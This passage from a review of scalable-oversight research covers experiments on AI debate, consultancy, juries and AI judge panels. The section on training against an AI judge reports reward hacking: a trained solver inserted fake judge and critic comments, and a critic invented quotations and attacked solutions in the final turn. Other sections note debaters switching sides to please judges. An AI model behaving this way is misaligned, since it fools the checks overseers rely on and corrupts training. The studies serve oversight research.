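After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% could say which side was biased, and 11% could name the type.

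People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were no more accurate, because distrusting the altered side is a mistake when that side is right. The cause is also uncertain, because people were asked about bias after choosing a side, and those who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Experience did not clearly protect judges either. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. Familiarity with the particular bias made no difference to whether people followed it. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

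Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence. After reading the explanations that about two thirds of the judges wrote, they found that people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the difference varied greatly between stories. In the one about a stolen necklace, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the one about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

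The paper also reports a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each used a single order, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. Showing judges the same debate in both orders would be a cleaner test.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

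People who use a chatbot generally see its answer before any argument against it. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess and then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

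GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the list were right on 73% and people without it on 74%, so someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done at least as well as the average participant. Poor quality may be one reason the list didn't help. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

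The checking also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. In a second wave of the experiment, participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The researchers attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

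A rise in confidence isn't necessarily irrational, however. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who searches and finds no contradiction should now be 83% confident in the answer. Responding correctly to the evidence in this way would still raise confidence in most of the wrong answers. Participants also moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't ignoring the facts altogether. The experiment establishes that 20 minutes of searching failed to catch most errors. Confirmation bias is a plausible reason, but weak searches would produce much the same pattern.

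Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They too were right 73% of the time on average, but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. The scores of people who had seen the AI's answers were much closer together. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that seeing the same AI answer led everyone to make the same mistakes. If it did, having several of them vote would do little to improve accuracy.

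### Gains that come from deferring

These results were less encouraging than those of a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. The researchers thought cross-examining the model had helped.

The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests a simpler explanation for one of the two sets of questions, a test of factual knowledge. People may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. Those who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, on average 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest among people who hadn't consulted it at all.

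This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one spots an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and relies on the model for the rest. If the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answers, together they get 82% right. If the model improves to 99%, the combination reaches 99.4%, so the person adds less than half a percentage point. The person also wouldn't notice if the model began deliberately giving wrong answers on subjects the person didn't know.

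The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and difficult questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The second set of questions, about long stories, didn't show this pattern, so deferring doesn't explain the gains there.

In a preliminary experiment that came closer to debate, 192 people each answered four questions with help from an older model, which was also right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, and they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and their planned tests found no overall benefit. Such a benefit would have been hard to detect, because a gain of 16 points on the quarter of questions that the model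 got wrong raises overall accuracy by only 4 points.

The researchers say that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and expert judges might do better. For future work, they recommend a stricter comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it favours. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

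### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who often began with false beliefs. It analysed 507 people's judgements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs.

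Each judge then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. One pair concerned whether the US government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The judge then read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. In the consultancy condition, the judge questioned a single copy instead.

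| Condition | Unit | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
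| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four from the right answer to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase for any single-judge method.

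The 16-point gain is probably too high. People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone, and at that stage accuracy had risen by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points, which is close to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found for COVID-19 claims.

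Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than the separate tests suggest. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The difference in improvement is clearer, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve.

Judges with a false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% correct, but were still wrong more often than right. Those with a true general belief improved from 62% to 70%. In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same subject, and 58% were right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is nearly the same as the 57.6% for the question under debate. But the 58% was not reliably better than guessing, and the margin of error allows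 for a difference between the two figures of more than 13 points in either direction.

The task had several limits, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. Some pairs of statements aren't clear opposites. In one pair, the US Army and the University of Hawai'i are working on 3D printing either to treat injured soldiers or to manufacture military equipment, but these could both be true. The debater with the false statement also had to argue consistently with the false general belief. In the debate about US policy, it had to deny that anyone had built a working supersonic airliner while its opponent cited Concorde. A debater free to choose a subtler falsehood might have done better.

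### Votes and discussions

The highest accuracy in the table, 65.3%, came from *confidence-weighted voting*, in which a judge's vote counts for more if the judge reports more confidence. One very confident judge can therefore outvote two hesitant ones. The researchers sorted 216 people who had judged debates individually into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted.

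The gains in the voting figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the voting figures measure the accuracy of groups rather than individuals. Suppose a debate raises the accuracy of individual judges from 45% to 60%. If three such judges decide independently, the accuracy of their majority verdict rises from 42.5% to 64.8%. The gain grows from 15 points to 22, though the debate's effect on each judge is the same. Most of the 19-point rise in the voting rows therefore comes from reading the debate.

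The right baseline for measuring what voting adds is the accuracy of individuals after the debate, which was 58.6% across the three experiments that supplied the judges. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, and the actual groups did so 62.5% of the time. Majority voting thus added about 4 points, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Weighting the votes by confidence added another 2.8 points, but that amounts to only two more correct verdicts, 47 instead of 45.

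Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Everyone in a group had read the same debate and nobody could look anything up, so they had little new information to share. A longer discussion, or one among people who knew different things, might have improved accuracy.

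In the version with AI models, each person talked to two models, one assigned to each answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI models as judges. Without special instructions, the larger commercial models answered most questions correctly even before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 85% to 79% after the debate, and GPT-5.2's went from 85% to 90%. Only the change for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. None of the three small open models improved, and the accuracy of one, Gemma, fell from 72% to 48%.

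The order of the arguments had a large effect on some small models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so the difference can't be due to easier questions. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

For the experiments with several AI judges, the researchers instructed some models to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. They then built panels of three or seven judges, with the true belief in the majority on half of the panels and the false belief on the rest. Three of their findings concern how to design a jury.

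Requiring a panel of three to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels with a true-belief majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 4% of the panels failed to agree, or roughly 16 of 386, and the total loss was 19 panels.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different AI models and gave them different personal backgrounds, but accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels had been right 61% of the time before they read the debate, so about half of their gain made up for the accuracy they had lost after reading it. Because the researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

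Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The design made this likely, because every majority was as narrow as possible, two to one in the small panels and four to three in the large ones. The experiment therefore couldn't test the usual advantage of a larger panel.

In panels of three identical models, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones in these panels, because minority judges with the true belief changed their answer more often than those with the false one. That difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the evidence that judges follow the majority is much stronger.

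### Informing judges while rewarding manipulation

Carro and colleagues found that debate helps people find the truth. They compared the same judges before and after a debate, and the debaters did not adapt to the judges. Liu and colleagues found that style can sway people's verdicts. They compared verdicts on debates that differed in how one side argued. Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different things.

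Suppose that the debater with the true answer wins 60% of the time when both sides argue plainly, and that a manipulative style raises the win rate of whichever side uses it by 9 percentage points. If only the debater with the true answer uses it, the true answer wins 69% of the time. If only the opponent uses it, the true answer wins 51% of the time. Each debater wins more often by using the style, whatever the other does, so training that rewards wins will encourage both sides to use it.

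If the two effects cancel out, the true answer will still win 60% of the time, and debate will help the judge. But some styles may be more useful to the side that is wrong. For example, a debater with good evidence has little need to present a false choice. If a style raises the true side's win rate by 9 points and the false side's by 15, the true answer will win only 54% of the time when both use it. Neither study had both sides use a manipulative style, and neither trained its debaters, so the size of this imbalance is unknown.

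*Confirmation bias* adds a difficulty that would remain even if debate worked as intended. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 85% of the questions given to Carro and colleagues' judges, while people correctly answered about 59% after reading a debate. Someone who wanted only the correct answer would have done better to ask the model. Debate is meant to help because one can't always assume the model is honest. The experiments so far provide little evidence about that situation, because the AI in these studies was wrong either by mistake or because the researchers had assigned it a false answer.

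### What this means for juries

Voudouris proposed juries as a partial answer to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by steering the argument toward points the judge gets wrong. The voting result supports the basic idea, since three judges do slightly better than one when their mistakes are largely unrelated and the debaters don't adapt to them.

Among the judges who explained their verdicts on the detective stories, accuracy varied widely from one story to another. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that a majority vote of five such judges would have if their mistakes within a story were independent.

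| Story | One judge | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | 72% | 86% |
| Diamond necklace | 66% | 78% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | 51% | 52% |
| Missing briefcase | 29% | 15% |
| Average | 55% | 58% |

The jury is better on average but much worse on the briefcase story, where most people found the case against the innocent suspect more convincing. A debater that could choose its question would choose one like that. A style that pushed most judges toward a false answer would also mislead a jury more often than a single judge.

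Weighting votes by confidence could make this better or worse. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's verdicts after a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Among the detective-story judges, the most confident were no more accurate than the others and were somewhat more likely to side with the altered argument. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether confidence would be a useful guide. Weighting by confidence would also favour the models in a jury of people and AI models. After the discussions between people and AI models, people reported an average confidence of 76. The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, even for those that held the false belief and were wrong more than two thirds of the time.

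The experiments with mixed AI panels provide the only direct evidence that a jury gains from having members with different weaknesses, but the debaters in them weren't trying to exploit any particular judge. None of these studies measured whether the styles that sway one group of people also sway another. People who get an AI model's answer before they deliberate may also end up sharing its mistakes. To avoid this, jurors would need to form their first opinions separately and before they learn which answer the AI prefers.

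## Experiments with AI models in place of human judges

People are too slow and expensive to make most of the judgments that training needs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about research at Google DeepMind, notes that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI models to judge the next ones during training. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but not judge individual answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) already replaces human raters in much the same way.

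Experiments that replace human judges with AI models assume that the models' verdicts match those people would give, in addition to the assumptions that debate and preference-based alignment already make. If a question has a right answer, a model that departs from human judgement may be more accurate. If people disagree, the model also has to reproduce how they split. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. An AI model that always picks A will get full marks on a benchmark that records only the majority's choice. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the people's choices scores A about 0.4 above B, while fitting it to the AI model's choices would widen the gap without limit, because those choices don't reflect the 40 people who prefer B.

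Rahman and colleagues used both human and AI judges in debates about COVID-19 claims. They gave some of the AI judges personas based on people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. After the debates, the AI judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. The greater accuracy of the judges with personas may make them useful, but it also means that they didn't imitate the human judges faithfully.

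### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the reading tasks, where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results on the other tasks were mixed.

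An AI judge's biases can also distort such comparisons. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an early study in which the AI judge agreed with a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy was certain to do badly whenever the consultant was wrong. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues later trained a calibrated judge, whose confidence matches how often it is right. With that judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

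In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared open consultancy with and without a critic. They let the judge see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it, and a second copy of that model served as the critic. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

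The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking, among the verdicts it got right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
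| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. It made no reliable difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge and the judge mostly summarized what it had written. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the results, adds that the habit of checking criticism tended to emerge as models became more capable.

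There were only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the data can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, reducing the rate of such mistakes by 7 to 10 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more important kind of error, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal hardly changed any verdicts. In the theory of debate, by contrast, most of the benefit comes from the later rounds. These tasks may have been simple enough for the critic to identify the flaw in its opening statement.

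### Training against an AI judge

A judge that is accurate at first may not stay accurate once a model is trained to get high scores from it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, studies *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob wrote a short critique of her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution and was not itself trained. If six votes favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. They used the correct answers to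 measure progress but not to train either system. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

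They measured hacking by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are uncorrelated with it. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. Alice had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice did not learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

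However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in hacking could therefore come from slower learning rather than from Bob's criticism.

In another experiment, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, as in preference-based alignment. This led to faster hacking than showing it one solution, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. In a further experiment, they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal from Alice made this weaker judge's verdicts more stable, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

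### Critics that hack the judge

Bob's critiques were much less impressive than Alice's solutions. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and called her errors catastrophic in bold type and capital letters. When the judge was weak, he invented quotations. When his critiques had no length limit, Bob soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

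Wells and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller experiment, described in the post *Research update: RL on debate games* (2026). They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Solution accuracy rose during training and ended above the consultancy baseline. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic at first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The published curves come from one training run for each method.

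Solutions can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a correct solution earns on average three times as much reward as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob for a similar reason. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob has done his job if he improves her answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. This works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. In mathematics, the judge can often redo the calculation, but Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

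### Many votes with little new information

A panel of AI judges may do little to correct the errors of a single judge if its members make the same mistakes. The simplest panel asks the same model several times, with random variation in its answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested such panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be hard for AI judges. The correlation between errors on repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 family of models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax family, where 1 would mean that a model made the same mistakes every time.

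With Qwen3-1.7B, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5%, and the majority of five 48.2%. This judge isn't a good test of voting because it was right less than half the time. Five independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached a correct majority only 43% of the time. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy drops from 83.7% for independent errors to 70.6% at a correlation of 0.7 and 70.0% at 0.95, so at the correlation found for Qwen3, four extra votes add almost nothing. These figures come from the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use, which matched their actual panels to within two percentage points.

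One might expect different models to make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main tests, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better explanation for how a short story ended. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

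To express how much the judges overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. By the same formula, five copies of a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes.

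| | Sentence pairs, MNLI | Sentence pairs, SNLI | Story endings, AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall from independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective votes, AI judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective votes, people | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The panel did no better than its best member on the first test and worse on the other two. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, who would almost never all be wrong together. When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair in the first test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that a mixed panel may gain something from discussion, which is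 a different procedure from voting.

Some of the shared errors Kohli counts may be interpretations that many people share. If 52 people choose one answer and 48 choose another, nine models that choose the second are all counted as wrong, though nearly half the people agree with them. This can't explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose between a better and a worse answer. A more telling result is that people's departures from the majority varied much more than the models' did, so a panel of AI judges gives a narrower range of opinion than a panel of people would.

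### Ten sets of questions that divide people

The narrow range of opinion matters most on *no-consensus questions*, where informed people disagree and no answer is accepted as correct. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collects about 900 such questions from ten datasets in seven categories. Each question has two opposing answers.

| Category | Datasets | Questions | Example |
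|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Scruples, MoCa (moral) | 143 | Whether to paralyse one patient to save four |
| Causal ambiguity | MoCa (causal) | 78 | Whether a father's delay caused his son's injury |
| Linguistic ambiguity | AlphaNLI | 100 | Which of two events explains the end of a story |
| Known unknowns | KUQ | 84 | Whether parallel universes exist |
| Subjective topics | A new set | 100 | Whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded |
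| Controversial questions | ProCon, ConflictingQA | 200 | Whether Adam and Eve were real people |
| Cultural and social norms | Social Chemistry, NormAd | 200 | Whether it is rude to bite one's nails in public |

The researchers had a record of people's answers for only four of the ten datasets. From these, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% support. For most of the other datasets, they judged from the topic that people would disagree. The categories also mix questions that people disagree on for lack of evidence, such as those about parallel universes, with matters of taste, such as live music. Radharapu and colleagues accept that some people would consider a question such as the one about Adam and Eve settled.

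The experiments tested five models in three roles: answering, judging and debating. As answerers, the models could choose either side or say that the question was debatable. As judges, they read a statement of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of the same model. They either compared the two statements, with a tie allowed, or scored each one from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. In the debates, two copies argued for three rounds and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The "debater" result therefore also comes from a judge, and doesn't show whether the debaters were neutral.

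The table shows how often each model stayed neutral by calling the question debatable, declaring a tie or giving both sides the same score. It averages the detailed results, weighting each dataset equally.

| Model | Answering | Scoring each side separately | Judging after a debate | Comparing two statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 36% | 11% |
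| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 23% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 62% | under 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 38% | 13% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **39%** | **33%** | **6%** |

The change was especially large on controversial questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku called 85% of them debatable when it answered directly, but declared a tie in only 10% of the debates about them. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which was neutral on 10% of the linguistic questions when it answered directly and on 59% after a debate.

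### What a tie means

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality may be a "facade" that appears only when they answer questions. The judges could declare a tie, so they didn't have to take a side. But their instructions were to assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a tie would mean that two statements were equally good, not that both views were reasonable. Someone who thinks that neither cats nor dogs make better pets can still find the case for cats better written.

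Some of the evidence supports this more innocent reading. The transcripts showed that the judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position itself. When the researchers replaced the statements with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral between them. A judge that simply favored one view could still have scored that answer higher, even without an argument.

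To test whether judges had fixed opinions, the researchers also had one model judge debates between copies of another. The rate of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model had argued. The researchers infer that judges keep their initial stance regardless of who debates. But a judge could declare the same number of ties and still pick different winners, so this result shows only that models differ in how readily they call a tie.

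Comparing the roles also weakens the claim that debate makes models less neutral. The judge of a debate performs the same task as the judge that compares two short statements, but it declared ties 33% of the time, compared with 6% for the other judge. On this comparison, debate made the judges more neutral, although the two conditions used different instructions. The 39% for separate scores is also hard to interpret because the judges gave most statements high marks on an 11-point scale, so many pairs would have matched by chance.

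Whether a judge keeps picking the same side matters more for training than why it picks that side. If the judge chooses the better-written statement and each side is equally often better written, the rewards will roughly balance. If the judge regularly favours one side, training will push the model toward that side, even if the judge has no opinion in any deeper sense. The paper found that judges tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" when scientific studies had produced mixed results. Even a reward model designed to preserve disagreement can only learn divisions that appear in the verdicts.

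Neutrality is also different from reproducing human opinion. If 65% of people would choose one answer, neither a judge that always declares a tie nor one that always sides with the majority shows how opinion is divided. Radharapu and colleagues compared the spread of the judges' verdicts with the spread of people's answers on the moral, causal and linguistic questions that had recorded human answers. Judges that compared two statements were further from the human pattern than judges that scored each one separately.

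All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones, so these rates may not describe current judges. Kohli's panel is newer, and its questions include some from AlphaNLI, one of the ten datasets. Those judges had to choose an answer, so the results don't measure their neutrality, but they suggest that newer models still disagree with each other less than people do on ambiguous questions.

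### Debaters that adapt to the judge's views

Debaters also change what they argue when they know the judge's opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They kept 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described one likely to disagree with it, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution might face a judge described as vindictive.

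All four models switched sides much more often when they had this description than when they knew nothing about the judge. The researchers call this sycophancy, but the models had been told to convince the judge, and a human debater who was free to choose a side might do the same. The result is more worrying for debate as a method than for the models' character. The truth gives a debater some reason to resist the judge's opinion on a factual question, but a debater rewarded for winning may have no such reason on a question of values. Debate would then return whatever the judge already thought.

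In the debates, the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side 84% to 86% of the time, even though the debaters changed. In consultancies, it did so 78% of the time. These rates are higher than the roughly 58% to 64% expected from a judge that tossed a coin, which would still appear to favour one side because its choices would rarely split evenly.

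This is better evidence of a fixed leaning than the rate of ties, but many of the questions were not contested, such as whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe or whether a student should cheat in an exam. Keeping only the questions on which every model gave stable answers also removed many of the hardest cases. The 84% to 86% therefore probably overstates how firmly an AI judge leans on questions that divide people.

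The models also won more often when they argued for the side they had originally favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when they asked GPT-5 to compare individual arguments without telling it which side each model had favoured, it rated the arguments that models made against their own view as clearer and more relevant. One possible explanation for both findings is that the judge shared most of the debaters' views, so the favoured side won because the judge already agreed with it rather than because the models argued better for it.

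### Looking for the crux

Debate ends with a winner even if the two sides have come to understand exactly why they differ. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed a different approach from human mediation. Their method works as follows:

1. Two models answer the same question independently and explain their answers.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
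3. Each updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers tested the method with two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and used two small models as judges. The test set had 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one model in a pair was right and the other wrong.

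| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two models explain their answers without interacting | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 64.6% |

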